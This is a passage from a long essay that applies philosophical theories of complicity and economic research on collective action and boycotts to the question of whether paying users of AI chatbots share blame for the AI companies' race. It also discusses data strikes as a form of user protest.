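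Kutz concluded that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference each of them makes. They must have a "participatory intention", an intention to do their own part in something the group does together. A bomb aimer intends to do his share of bombing Dresden, so the bombing is his act as well as his comrades'. An airman who hates the mission and flies only because he fears a court martial still intentionally takes part, though he may deserve less blame.

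A woman who pays OpenAI $20 a month for help with her letters doesn't seem to have such an intention. She and the company share one aim, that she should get her answers and it should get her money. But critics object to the race, not the sale, and nothing she does is meant as her part in the race. If OpenAI falls short of its sales target, an employee may work late to make up for it, but the subscriber won't buy a second subscription to help.

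Kutz also describes a bank robbery by two partners. Their driver knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank, and their gun comes from a dealer who should have checked his customer's police record. If intentions decide who takes part, the driver does, because he meant to help with a robbery. The dealer only meant to sell a gun, so he may deserve blame for carelessness but not for taking part in the robbery. An ordinary subscriber looks more like the dealer than the driver.

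Some subscribers do intend their money to help an AI company compete, such as someone who pays for Claude to keep Anthropic ahead of its rivals, or an enthusiast who buys OpenAI's most expensive plan to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. If the race is wrong, these subscribers are complicit under Kutz's theory, but customers who have never thought about the race are not. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to blame ordinary users.

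Kutz knew that people who cause climate change do not act together as a bomber fleet does, and he suggested that they participate in a way of life. Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, sympathises with this suggestion but thinks the emphasis on intention makes Kutz's theory hard to extend to harms like climate change.

### Knowledge, plans and causes

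Later philosophers loosened Kutz's condition. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people are to blame for collective harms in which they *knowingly* participate, even if they don't help cause them. That could cover a subscriber who follows the news about AI. But it depends heavily on what counts as participating, since the café owner who feeds OpenAI's engineers also knows whom he is feeding. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, finds it hard to see a purchase as joining a group action. That seems right about most shopping, since buyer and seller want different things from a sale and needn't care about each other's purposes.

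Salomone-Sehr (2024), in *Complicity*, proposes that being complicit is, roughly, participating with others in carrying out a wrongful plan. This gives some reason to treat the subscriber differently from the café owner. OpenAI plans to spend its customers' money on research and computing, so a customer who pays does what the plan requires of her, while the plan doesn't depend on where the engineers have lunch. Yet plans often rely on people who take no part in them. A burglar may count on a householder leaving for work at eight, but she doesn't help carry out the burglary by leaving, even if she has noticed a stranger watching the house. The subscriber differs from the householder mainly in giving the company something it uses, so the distinction again relies on the idea of contribution.

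The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that complicity always involves a causal contribution. In *Complicity and causality* (2007), he discusses Solzhenitsyn's resolve to let lies come into the world, but not through him. Gardner denies that a wrong can come into the world through someone who makes no difference to it. An accomplice does make a difference, through another person's act. If Gardner is right, someone whose subscription changes nothing is not complicit, and the question is again what effects a subscription can be expected to have.

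Gardner then has to say either that each airman over Dresden made some difference or that some of them were not complicit. The first answer isn't far-fetched, because in most bombing raids a given pilot's bombs kill some people who would have survived everyone else's.

### Lepora and Goodin's factors

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, gives the most detailed method for comparing degrees of complicity. Their short summary of the book, published under the same title in 2017, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. The getaway driver in a bank robbery is more than complicit, because his driving is part of the robbery. Someone who pardons a crime after it is over is less than complicit,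 because the pardon contributes nothing to it.

The word "potentially" lets Lepora and Goodin deal with cases like Dresden. When four marksmen in a firing squad hit the prisoner's heart at the same moment, each would have made a difference if the other three rifles had jammed, and for Lepora and Goodin that is enough. To measure how "central" a contribution is, they take all the ways the wrong might come about, weight them by probability, and work out the proportion in which the contribution would be necessary. If there are ten equally likely ways and the helper's act is necessary in three, the proportion is 0.3. They also count the size of the contribution. A customer whose payment could not matter in any realistic circumstances would therefore not be complicit. On this point they are closer to Kagan than to Kutz.

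According to Lepora and Goodin, blame for complicity is a function of four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Joseph Reagle, a scholar of online communities, gives the arithmetic in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P)

Here R is responsibility, B is the badness of the wrong, C is the contribution and P is the shared purpose. A helper is responsible only if she acts voluntarily and knows, or should know, that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. If any of these conditions is not met, R is zero and so is the blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it, because she does not act voluntarily.

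Badness in the formula means how bad the deed is, which may differ from how much the person who does it is to blame. In one of the book's examples, Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. AI executives often say that competition leaves them no choice. Even if that excuses them, it doesn't excuse their customers, whose blame depends on how bad the race is, not on how much the executives are to blame.

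### A free user, a paying user and an engineer

For example, one man uses the free version of ChatGPT for recipes, a consultant pays $200 a month and uses it all day, and an engineer trains models at OpenAI. If each factor has a value between 0 and 1, and the race is as bad as the scale allows, then B is 1.

The free user's $2.50 a year in advertising is 5 hundred-billionths of OpenAI's $50 billion, leaving aside what his conversations are worth as data. The consultant's $2,400 is about 5 hundred-millionths. If the engineer is one of 2,000 equally important technical staff, she contributes 5 ten-thousandths of the work. Using these shares for C is open to Parfit's objection to dividing up a group's effect, but they can stand in for expected effects if the company's progress roughly follows its resources. The values for responsibility and shared purpose are guesses. The free user only half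 knows that he helps the company and only half understands what is wrong with the race, while the engineer knows both very well.

| Person | R | C | P | R × B × C | R × P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | 0.25 | 5 in 100 billion | 0 | about 1 in 80 billion | 0 |
| Consultant | 0.8 | 5 in 100 million | 0 | 4 in 100 million | 0 |
| Engineer | 1 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 |

The ranking would stay the same under almost any change to these guesses, since the engineer contributes ten thousand times as much as the consultant, who contributes a thousand times as much as the free user. The totals are much less reliable. Nearly all of the engineer's score comes from the second half of the formula, which depends on what counts as the wrongdoer's purpose. The airmen over Dresden were trying to destroy a city, but nobody at OpenAI is trying to cause a disaster. If the purpose is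 to build the most capable AI first, the engineer probably shares it. If the purpose has to be endangering people, her P is zero and her score drops from about 0.5 to 0.0005.

The formula also gives a strange result for fans. If the consultant cheers OpenAI on a little, so that her P is 0.01, her score rises to 0.008, sixteen times that of an engineer who builds the technology purely for the salary. It is hard to believe that mild enthusiasm is worse than building it. The second half of Reagle's formula leaves out both the badness of the wrong and the size of the contribution, so it needs at least some adjustment before anyone uses it to compare people whose contributions differ this much.

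The fact that a contribution is tiny doesn't settle the matter either, because there is no natural limit to how bad the race could be. Suppose a year of OpenAI's work adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that all eight billion people will die. That makes eight million expected deaths, of which the consultant's share is about 0.4. If the added risk is instead one in a billion, her share is less than a millionth of a death. How dangerous the race is therefore matters far more to her blame than whether she counts as having shared a purpose.

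An engineer at an AI company can also be complicit in a way that does not depend on how much she contributes. Herlinde Pauer-Studer argues in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that people can become complicit because their professional roles depend on the principles of the organisation they work for. An engineer whose job is to make the next model more capable can't easily describe that job without mentioning what the company is trying to do, whereas a customer has no comparable role.

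The blame that Lepora and Goodin calculate is only *pro tanto*, so other considerations may outweigh it. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies their factors to fertility doctors whose clinics advertise expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who offers these treatments has a case to answer. She may answer it by challenging the clinic, reducing her own part, or at least openly justifying her role while raising concerns. A colleague who never offers them but says nothing acquiesces in the practice without being complicit in it. By this standard, a subscriber to an AI product wouldn't necessarily have to cancel, but she would at least have to justify her subscription openly and raise her concerns.

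Lepora and Goodin also think that contributing to a wrong can be right if there is no other way to achieve a greater good. An aid agency may have to supply a warlord in order to feed the hungry. Engineers who join a frontier AI company to make its models safer often reason like this. Their defence is weaker if they could do similar work at a university or a government institute.

### Buyers of factory-farmed meat

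A buyer contributes to something along with many others, and that may matter even if her own purchase makes no difference. Martin (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, contrasted Kagan's argument about small chances with Elizabeth Harman's argument that each buyer of factory-farmed meat is a "joint cause" of the industry's market support. Martin suspected that complicity involved more than being a joint cause. In a later essay on factory farming, she looked for the missing element in how consumers signal demand as a group. Each buyer knowingly belongs to the group whose business the farms exist to win.

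This fits AI companies fairly well, since their sales and user numbers help them attract investors. But Martin's account is harder to apply to reluctant members of the group. A customer who pays for ChatGPT sends OpenAI the same signal as any other customer, even if she also campaigns for a law to slow AI development. It isn't obvious that her purchase cancels out the opposite signal that her campaigning sends to her government.

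Julia Driver described her work on complicity in *Featured Philosop-her* (Driver 2014). Writing about meat the following year, she distinguished between participating in a wrongful practice and tolerating it. Vegetarians who never object to what others eat can be complicit by tolerating it. Applied to AI, the distinction counts against the idea that cancelling a subscription is enough to avoid complicity. It also spreads complicity very thinly, because almost everybody tolerates the race.

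All these arguments need a limit. An essay by the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, offers one by arguing that complicity is wrong only for people who have reasonable alternatives. In its example, Alice may deal with a racist estate agent because she would otherwise become homeless. Most meat eaters have reasonable alternatives, and so do people who use a chatbot only to plan holidays. A blind user who relies on a chatbot may not, nor may an employee whose manager insists on Claude.

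### Complicity that nobody can avoid

Some philosophers think that people can be complicit even without a reasonable alternative. Williams develops this view from Kant, starting with the notorious claim that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Tamar Schapiro replied that honesty belongs to a relationship in which both sides act in good faith. The murderer has already betrayed that relationship, she argued, so an honest answer follows the letter of morality but makes the speaker complicit in murder. Lying is better but still second best, because the murderer has left the speaker no fully good way to treat him.

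Unjust institutions can put whole populations in this position. Williams takes an example from the philosopher Lucy Allais in which a rich person meets a beggar. If she gives nothing he may starve, but even if she gives, he still depends on her goodwill for what he should have by right, so nothing she can do in that encounter would be wholly right. Williams argues that she also lends the unjust society "moral support" by living as a member of it, whatever she thinks of it. He draws the same conclusion about people in rich countries and the climate.

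Williams allows that people can opt out of factory farming and sweatshop clothing, even though doing so will probably make no difference. Chatbot subscriptions are similar, because anyone can cancel one. But someone who cancels ChatGPT probably still uses Google's search engine, owns shares in Microsoft through a pension fund, and deals with a bank or a tax office that runs on these companies' services. Williams's account fits this remaining involvement better than it fits the subscription.

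The usual objection is that nobody is to blame for what they can't avoid. Williams more or less agrees, since he doesn't regard this kind of complicity as guilt. He sees it as a charge that people should bring mainly against themselves, as a first step towards changing how they live together. He concedes that it can degenerate into "hand-wringing". His account is a weak argument for giving up ChatGPT in particular, because a person who gives it up remains complicit in his sense. It better explains why conscientious people who have cancelled everything may still feel uneasy.

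The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young kept the idea of involvement and dropped the blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which appeared after her death, she contrasted two models of responsibility. The liability model looks back at a wrong and picks out the guilty, as a court does. Young thought it unsuited to sweatshops, where shoppers, shops and contractors mostly follow accepted rules and nobody's single act explains the workers' misery. On her "social connection model", everyone whose actions help to produce the injustice shares a duty to work with others to change it. Four things determine how much each person should do:

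- *Power*: how much influence she has over the process.
- *Privilege*: how much she benefits from it.
- *Interest*: how much she stands to gain from changing it. Young includes victims here.
- *Collective ability*: whether she belongs to a group that can already act together.

The purchasing manager at a bank that spends millions on Claude has power. The consultant with the $200 plan has privilege, because her business profits from the race. Everyone has an interest, since a catastrophe would kill people whether or not they had used AI, but translators who are losing work to AI have a more immediate one. A trade union or a professional association has collective ability. The man with the recipes has little beyond the interest he shares with everyone else.

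Under Young's model, a subscriber who campaigns for limits on AI development may be doing her share, even if someone who cancels and does nothing else is not. But Young wrote about injustices that nobody in particular decides on, and the AI race has identifiable decision-makers. She didn't want to abolish the liability model, so a critic can blame executives for their choices and also ask users to help change the conditions in which executives make them.

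In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that Young can't leave blame out so easily. If a person has a duty to work for change this year and does nothing, next year she is at fault for that failure. The objection seems right, and it gives a more plausible version of the charge against users. They would be to blame for ignoring the race while they benefited from it, rather than for each monthly payment.

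### A university that tries to keep its hands clean

De Fine Licht points out that universities can do more together than most users can. AI companies recruit their graduates and want them as customers, so universities that acted together might get the companies to behave better. But he denies that a single university should ban generative AI or severely restrict it. He considers the harm such a ban might prevent and the argument that a university that allowed students to use AI would be taking part in wrongdoing, even if a ban would change nothing.

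He has three kinds of wrong in mind. AI companies have relied on workers in Kenya and Nigeria who sift through disturbing material for as little as $1.50 an hour. Training uses a lot of electricity, about 50 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4 by the estimate he cites. And companies may misuse what students type. He answers the participation argument by saying that none of these wrongs is essential to AI. Companies could pay fairly and use clean power, and universities could press them to do so or buy licences that protect privacy. Universities could also use tools that other developers build on open models, which would distance them further from the original wrong.

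His main objection is that the argument proves too much. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If taking part in a wrongful system gives a university a strong reason to ban something, the university must ban it.
2. Miners and manufacturers damage the environment and exploit workers when they produce the materials for computers and servers.
3. So a university that bans generative AI for this reason must also ban computers and servers.
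4. A university without computers could hardly teach or do research.
5. Since that conclusion is absurd, the first premise must be false.

The absurdity of banning computers works against the view that participation is always decisively wrong. It is a weaker objection to a view like Lepora and Goodin's, on which complicity counts against an act but can be outweighed. A university can't function without computers but functioned without chatbots until 2022, so it could consistently accept complicity in the first case and refuse it in the second. De Fine Licht would reply that chatbots matter too, especially to students with little money or time, and that banning them may create a genuine dilemma. But then the answer depends on weighing harms against benefits, and the absurdity of banning computers is no longer a reason to allow chatbots. Consistency might also lead a university that worries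 about the people who label data for ChatGPT to look into who mines the cobalt in its computers.

De Fine Licht does not discuss the race, and neither his arguments nor the replies to them automatically apply to it. A company can raise its workers' wages and still sell the same product, but the race is much harder to separate from the product because the companies are racing to improve what the customer is paying for. Switching to tools built on open models doesn't obviously help, since the developers of those models may also be competing in the race. But underpaying workers is clearly wrong and has identifiable victims, while many thoughtful people think that the benefits of rapid AI development justify its risks. Anyone who extends the participation argument to the race must therefore first show that the race is wrong.

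His objection about consistency also applies here in a new form. Universities teach machine learning, send their graduates to frontier companies and run their email on Google's or Microsoft's servers. If buying ChatGPT licences makes a university complicit in the race, these activities may too, and training the engineers probably contributes more. A critic could accept that conclusion and still argue for giving up the licences first, because that is easier than closing a computer science department.

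### Complicity in a risk

The worst that critics fear from the race has not happened and may never happen, but that doesn't rule out complicity. Someone who lends his car to a drunk friend is complicit in drunk driving even if the friend gets home without hitting anyone, because it is wrong to expose people to such a danger for no good reason. Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the person could reasonably have expected when she made it, whether or not the wrong eventually occurs. On their view, a subscriber in 2026 is equally blameworthy whether AI turns out well or destroys the world.

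If the wrong lies in taking the risk, then users contribute to something that is already happening. Philosophers disagree about whether merely being at risk harms a person, but the argument requires only that the companies act wrongly when they impose the risk. The drunken driver is easy to judge, because everyone knows roughly how dangerous he is and nobody gains much from his trip. An ambulance driver who speeds through a red light also endangers strangers, but most people approve. Supporters of rapid AI development think the companies are more like the ambulance driver, because they expect AI to cure diseases.

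An honest user who can't tell which comparison is better has a partial excuse. Lepora and Goodin's formula requires that she knew or should have known that she was contributing to a wrong. Stanbury and colleagues likewise set aside treatments about which doctors reasonably disagree, arguing that people must discuss whether a practice is wrong before they can ask who is responsible for opposing it. The excuse is only partial because even someone who is unsure whether a friend is drunk has reason not to lend him a car. It is weaker for people who have looked into the race and concluded that it is reckless, but keep paying for the products.

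Distance also reduces a subscriber's responsibility. Lepora and Goodin hold that a contribution weighs less when many chances and choices lie between it and the wrong. Before a subscription could help cause a catastrophe, executives would have to decide what to train, testers would have to miss the danger or keep quiet about it, and governments would have to let the company proceed, and any of them might prevent the catastrophe. Whether the contribution can be undone also matters. A subscriber can leave next month, although she won't get back what she has paid, whereas an engineer who discovers a better way to train models can't make her colleagues forget it.

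Customers who kept paying after a harm such as the Hugging Face breach cannot have contributed to that harm by doing so. But Lepora and Goodin argue that condoning one wrong can help sustain a practice and so contribute to the next. If almost nobody leaves after such an incident, the company learns that it loses few customers over incidents. One customer who stays adds very little to that evidence, and if she stays because she never heard about the breach, she has not condoned it.

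## Why refusing together is hard, and when boycotts have worked: research from 1965 to 2025

A company learns almost nothing when one customer cancels after a scandal. It would learn a great deal if ten million cancelled in the same month, so critics of the AI race hope that users will refuse together. For sixty years, economists and political scientists have studied why people so often fail to act together even when they would all gain from it. More recently, some have measured how boycotts affect companies' sales.

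### A million subscribers

The American economist Mancur Olson wrote the first book-length study of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a large group often fails to provide something all its members want, because each member benefits whether or not she contributes. David Hume had seen this in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he shirks, but a thousand can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others.

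Suppose an AI company has a million subscribers, and each pays $20 a month for a product worth $35 to her, so quitting would lose her $15 a month. Suppose also that each departure slows the race a little, which reduces the expected harm to the million subscribers by a total of $40 a month, shared equally among them. Someone who quits alone loses $15 a month and avoids 0.004 cents of harm. If everyone quits, each loses $15 a month but avoids $40 of harm, a net gain of $25.

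| What the other subscribers do | Her monthly gain if she stays | Her monthly gain if she quits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else quits | 0 | −$15 |
| 400,000 others quit | $16 | $1 |
| All the others quit | $40 | $25 |

She is $15 better off if she stays, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody quits and they all miss the $25.

This conclusion assumes that she cares only about herself. Her departure would cost her $15 and save the whole group $40, so a subscriber who gave everyone's interests equal weight would quit even if no one else did. But she might doubt that one departure removes any harm. In *The Boycott Puzzle*, John and Klein (2003) distinguish this "small-agent" problem, the economists' version of the inefficacy objection, from the free-rider problem. The example rules out the small-agent problem by assuming that harm falls steadily with each departure, not only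 at thresholds.

A group of subscribers can also gain by quitting without the rest. If 375,000 quit, they remove $15 million of harm, or $15 for each of the million subscribers, which equals what each leaver gives up. Any larger group comes out ahead even if everybody else stays. With 400,000 leavers, each leaver gains $1 and each subscriber who stays gains $16. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that such a subgroup has a collective action problem of its own, and that its members may resent those who benefit without contributing. People dislike being taken advantage of, and some will refuse to contribute for that reason even when contributing would leave them better off.

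Olson's remedy was to give those who take part a private benefit, as trade unions do when they offer members cheap insurance. Boycott organisers could offer people who leave a discount on other software, but it would have to be worth about $15 a month to them. Smaller groups can act together more easily. The five customers who provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 are more like Hume's two neighbours than like a million subscribers, though each may fear giving up a tool that its competitors keep.

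### When other people bear the harm

Suppose that 90 percent of the harm falls on people who don't subscribe. If all the subscribers quit, each gives up $15 and avoids only $4 of harm, so each ends up $11 worse off. Each departure still leaves the world $25 better off overall, but non-subscribers receive nearly all the benefit. Subscribers who care only about themselves therefore no longer have a reason to agree to quit together. With these figures, subscribers would have to bear more than 37.5 percent of the harm to come out ahead by quitting together.

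The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about climate change. Nations that emit too much will all suffer for it eventually, but old and rich people alive now leave most of the harm to the young and the poor of the future. The entry therefore says that for individuals, climate change is not a collective action problem but "worse than that".

AI customers may be in a similar position. About 100 million of the world's eight billion people pay for ChatGPT. If the harm of the race fell evenly on everyone, these customers would bear one eightieth of it, so they would gain from quitting together only if each subscription did more than $1,200 of harm a month. Someone who expects the race to end in human extinction may believe a subscription does that much harm, but few subscribers will.

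Non-users could in principle pay subscribers to leave, since each departure costs the subscriber $15 and saves other people $36. But they would have to raise the money, and each would prefer that someone else gave it. That leaves laws and appeals to conscience. The theories of complicity fit this case better than the first case, because a subscriber who stays is harming outsiders, not just letting down other members of her group.

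### Waiting for others to leave

Many people would quit if they saw enough others doing it. In 1978, the American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences in how many others each person waits for can greatly change how many people act. Suppose one of 100 subscribers will leave whatever happens, a second will leave once one person has left, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 will leave. But if the second subscriber also waits for two others, only the first will leave.

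Opinion in the two groups is almost identical, so a failed boycott is weak evidence that few people sympathised with it. A poll in which 20 percent of users say they are willing to quit is also weak evidence that they will. Organisers need a critical mass, which means enough early leavers that others keep leaving without further effort.

Such a chain depends on people noticing who has left. In 2023, American conservatives boycotted the beer Bud Light after it worked with a transgender influencer. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, report that people who drank socially were more likely to give it up than people who mostly drank in private. A chatbot subscription is more private than a bottle of beer, and other people don't see that someone has cancelled unless that person talks about it.

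### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract addresses the fear of going first with a pledge that binds each signer only if enough others sign. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter similarly collects backers' money only if a project reaches its goal. In the example, suppose the pledge takes effect at 500,000 signatures. If exactly that many people sign, harm falls by $20 for every subscriber, and each signer gains $5 after giving up her $15. If too few sign, nobody has to quit.

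The pledge protects signers against a useless sacrifice, but it doesn't remove the temptation to let others sign. A selfish subscriber who expects 600,000 signatures without hers does better to stay out. Organisers could make every signature necessary by requiring all million, but then a single customer could defeat the plan by refusing. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay signers a small sum if the pledge fails, which gives even people who expect it to fail a reason to sign. At $5 each, a pledge that just missed 500,000 signatures would cost the organiser about $2.5 million, so the plan would need a wealthy backer who believed in it.

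A pledge to cancel is hard to verify because only the company knows who has cancelled, and a signer who sends in a receipt can subscribe again the following week. The Free State Project, an American libertarian group, asked people to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but years later only a minority had moved. Moving is much harder than cancelling a subscription, so a chatbot pledge might do better, especially if signers paid a deposit that was refunded after six months without an account.

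The required number must also be small enough for people to believe that a campaign can reach it, and large enough to matter to the company. Half a million people paying $20 a month bring in $120 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. About 21 million subscribers, a fifth of all those who pay, would have to cancel to cut that revenue by a tenth.

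Finally, the pledge does little against the race if signers can easily switch to another frontier AI company. The $40 of harm disappears only if a signer's money stops funding the race, and a signer who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini still funds it. A pledge could prevent this by covering every frontier company. But quitting would then cost each signer more than $15, because she could no longer fall back on the next best product, and fewer people would sign.

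### Why people join boycotts anyway

If most people were as selfish as the subscriber in the example, there would be hardly any boycotts. John and Klein called the question of why boycotts happen anyway the boycott puzzle, and tried to explain it by psychological motives, such as guilt and an inflated sense of one's own influence. Klein, Smith and John studied consumers during a boycott of a multinational that had closed factories in *Why we Boycott* (2004). People who found the closures egregious were more likely to join, but only a minority of them did.

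Four things predicted who joined the boycott: the wish to make a difference, the chance to think better of oneself, the arguments a person accepted against boycotting, and how much they would miss the products. One of those arguments was that a single shopper buys too little to matter. Philosophers debate this as the inefficacy objection, and it seems to keep some shoppers from joining. But people who reject a boycott for other reasons may also use it as an excuse, and a survey can't easily tell the two groups apart.

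People who signed one online boycott petition gave similar reasons in their comments, including anger, a desire to punish the company, moral duty and a belief in consumers' power, according to Faunalytics' *What Motivates Consumers To Participate In Boycotts*, a research summary. Posting a comment takes little effort, though, and anger fades. People who cancel in anger may come back sooner than those who cancel to keep a clear conscience, who have a lasting reason to stay away.

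### Which boycotts won concessions

The sociologist Brayden King has assembled the best evidence on what boycotts achieve. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), his assistants searched five national American newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. They found 133, aimed at 189 targets. The most common cause was religious groups' complaints about things like sex on television. King reports that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for instance, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition considered racist, and announced it would spend more with minority-owned businesses.

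King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, concluded that boycotts work mainly by damaging companies' reputations rather than by reducing their sales. He found that companies were most likely to concede when the press covered a boycott heavily, and that coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had recently declined.

His later study measured investors' reactions by comparing each company's share price over two days with the price predicted from its earlier movements and the rest of the market. The price fell by an average of 0.5 percent when activists announced a boycott, and by 0.7 percent for each further day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Large companies were more vulnerable, while companies with spare cash lost less. Demonstrations and celebrities brought more newspaper articles but had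 no effect on the initial fall in the share price. An analysis of 342 protests, which BYU News describes, likewise found that the number of protesters made no difference to the share price, but the number of paragraphs the *New York Times* printed did.

These falls are small, and share prices reflect what investors expect a boycott to cost, which may be more than its actual cost. But a company that needs new capital, as OpenAI does, has to care about what investors expect, so bad publicity could hurt it more than the lost subscriptions do.

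The sociologist Sarah Soule gives more weight to sales. In *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021), her side of a debate with King, she notes that sales fell 4.7 percent after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and that Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in 2009 during a boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. Students had persuaded nearly a hundred universities to end or suspend their contracts with one of the company's brands, and the company agreed to rehire 1,200 workers. Millions of shoppers can't coordinate and check on one another the way a hundred universities can.

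A concession may also fall well short of what the campaigners wanted. McDonnell and King found in *Keeping Up Appearances* that companies responded to boycotts by publicizing more good works. An AI company could similarly fund a safety institute while continuing to train its next model.

King's figure of a quarter also applies only to boycotts that made the national news. He acknowledges this and argues that obscure boycotts are less interesting theoretically, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to join a new one. The six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, according to UT Austin (2017). Suppose activists call 1,000 boycotts and 130 of them make the news. If a quarter of those succeed and one in fifty of the others does, about 50 succeed in total, or 5 percent. The true rate is unknown because nobody has a list of the boycotts that went unnoticed.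 The data also have some bias in the other direction, because they leave out companies that give in after the first angry letter.

The best-known boycotts are an even more select group. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for more than a year in 1955 and 1956, but the buses were desegregated only after the courts ruled segregation unconstitutional in a lawsuit that ran alongside the boycott. Campaigners who cite Montgomery as proof that boycotts work should also mention the lawsuit.

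### Beans, beer and electric cars

Sales records are more direct evidence than newspapers. In July 2020, the head of Goya, which makes Latin American food, praised President Trump. Many of Goya's customers were Latinos who leaned Democratic, and some prominent Latinos called for a boycott, while Trump's supporters urged people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) compared purchases before and after he praised Trump, using records from 33,486 households that had bought Goya products. Sales rose by 22 percent for two weeks and were back to normal within three. Goya's Latino customers did not significantly cut their purchases.

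Goya was a special case in some ways. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) points out that only 7 percent of American households bought Goya's products regularly and so could boycott them, whereas anyone could buy a can of beans in support. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on "Frontiers"*, also stressed that the circumstances may have been exceptional. ChatGPT, like Goya, has more potential buyers than regular customers. It has about ten free users for every paying one, and any of them could subscribe to spite the boycotters. Kellogg Insight adds that Spotify, the music service, kept gaining subscribers despite a boycott. Of these companies, Spotify is the most like a chatbot, because it charges a monthly fee and learns its users' tastes.

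Bud Light did much worse. Liaukonyte and colleagues tracked 150,000 households and found that sales were down 28 percent in the first three months and 32 percent in the last quarter of 2023. Shops gave the beer less shelf space in response, so it also lost customers who had never joined the boycott. Its share of American beer sales in shops was 6.5 percent in July 2024, down from more than 10 percent before the boycott (Fortune, 2024). Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School told a reporter that this was an exception to decades of largely ineffective boycotts (Penn Today, *Bud Light boycott still hammers local distributors one year later*).

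A likely reason is that other light beers taste much the same. *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), a post on an economics blog, summarises the economist Aljoscha Janssen's study of 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light. These households cut their Bud Light purchases by 34 to 37 percent, or about 160 ounces a month, and bought 70 to 90 ounces more of other beers. So about half of the lost volume went to competitors, and the households bought less alcohol overall.

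Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, used monthly car registrations from every American county to estimate how many sales Tesla lost because of Elon Musk's politics. Before he bought Twitter in October 2022, Tesla sales were growing faster in more Democratic counties than in others. Afterwards, that pattern reversed. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million sales by April 2025, at least two thirds as many as it actually made. Other makers of electric and hybrid cars gained nearly one sale for each one Tesla lost, which suggests that almost all of the lost customers switched to another brand.

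The exact numbers are uncertain. One method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but Democratic counties might have run out of keen early buyers anyway. The other compares Teslas with rival electric and hybrid cars and gives a similar answer, but it assumes that each lost Tesla sale went to one of those rivals. The paper had also not been peer reviewed. Most of these buyers had come to dislike Musk and weren't answering a call to boycott. He also stayed in the news for years, whereas MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) reports that the anger at Goya lasted for one news cycle.

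The three cases suggest that customers leave in large numbers when they have a close substitute and a lasting reason. That helps a boycott of one AI company, because Claude and Gemini do most of what ChatGPT does, but it makes the AI race as a whole harder to boycott. If 21 million people cancelled ChatGPT and behaved like the beer drinkers, about half of the $5 billion a year they had been paying would go to OpenAI's competitors. If they behaved like the car buyers, nearly all of it would. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT would run into this problem.

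### Withholding data

Users can also strike by refusing to supply data. In a 2019 paper, the computer scientists Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such "data strikes" with MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They removed some users' ratings, trained a recommendation system on the rest and measured how much worse it became at picking films people liked. They concluded that data strikes could be effective and could strengthen an ordinary boycott. But the first ratings improve such a system far more than later ones do, so a strike has to be large to do noticeable damage.

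In 2021, Vincent and Hecht simulated what happens when users give their data to a company's competitor instead. In some cases, a fifth of the users could bring a small competitor to 80 percent of the performance that the original company achieved with everybody's data. This could help people who want to break a monopoly, but critics of the AI race would be helping another company catch up. The original company would also lose little, because if a fifth of the data is enough for most of the performance, losing a fifth will barely reduce it.

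These results carry over poorly to today's language models. A film recommender like the simulated one learns only from its users' ratings, whereas a language model learns from web pages, books, code and text that companies buy or generate with other models. If chats made up 5 percent of the training text and a fifth of users withheld theirs, the company would lose 1 percent of its text. A model that has already learned from old chats doesn't get worse when its users stop sharing new ones, so a strike could affect only its successors. Specialists may have more leverage, because a company could probably replace a million requests for recipes but not the corrections of the few tax lawyers who use its model in Estonian.

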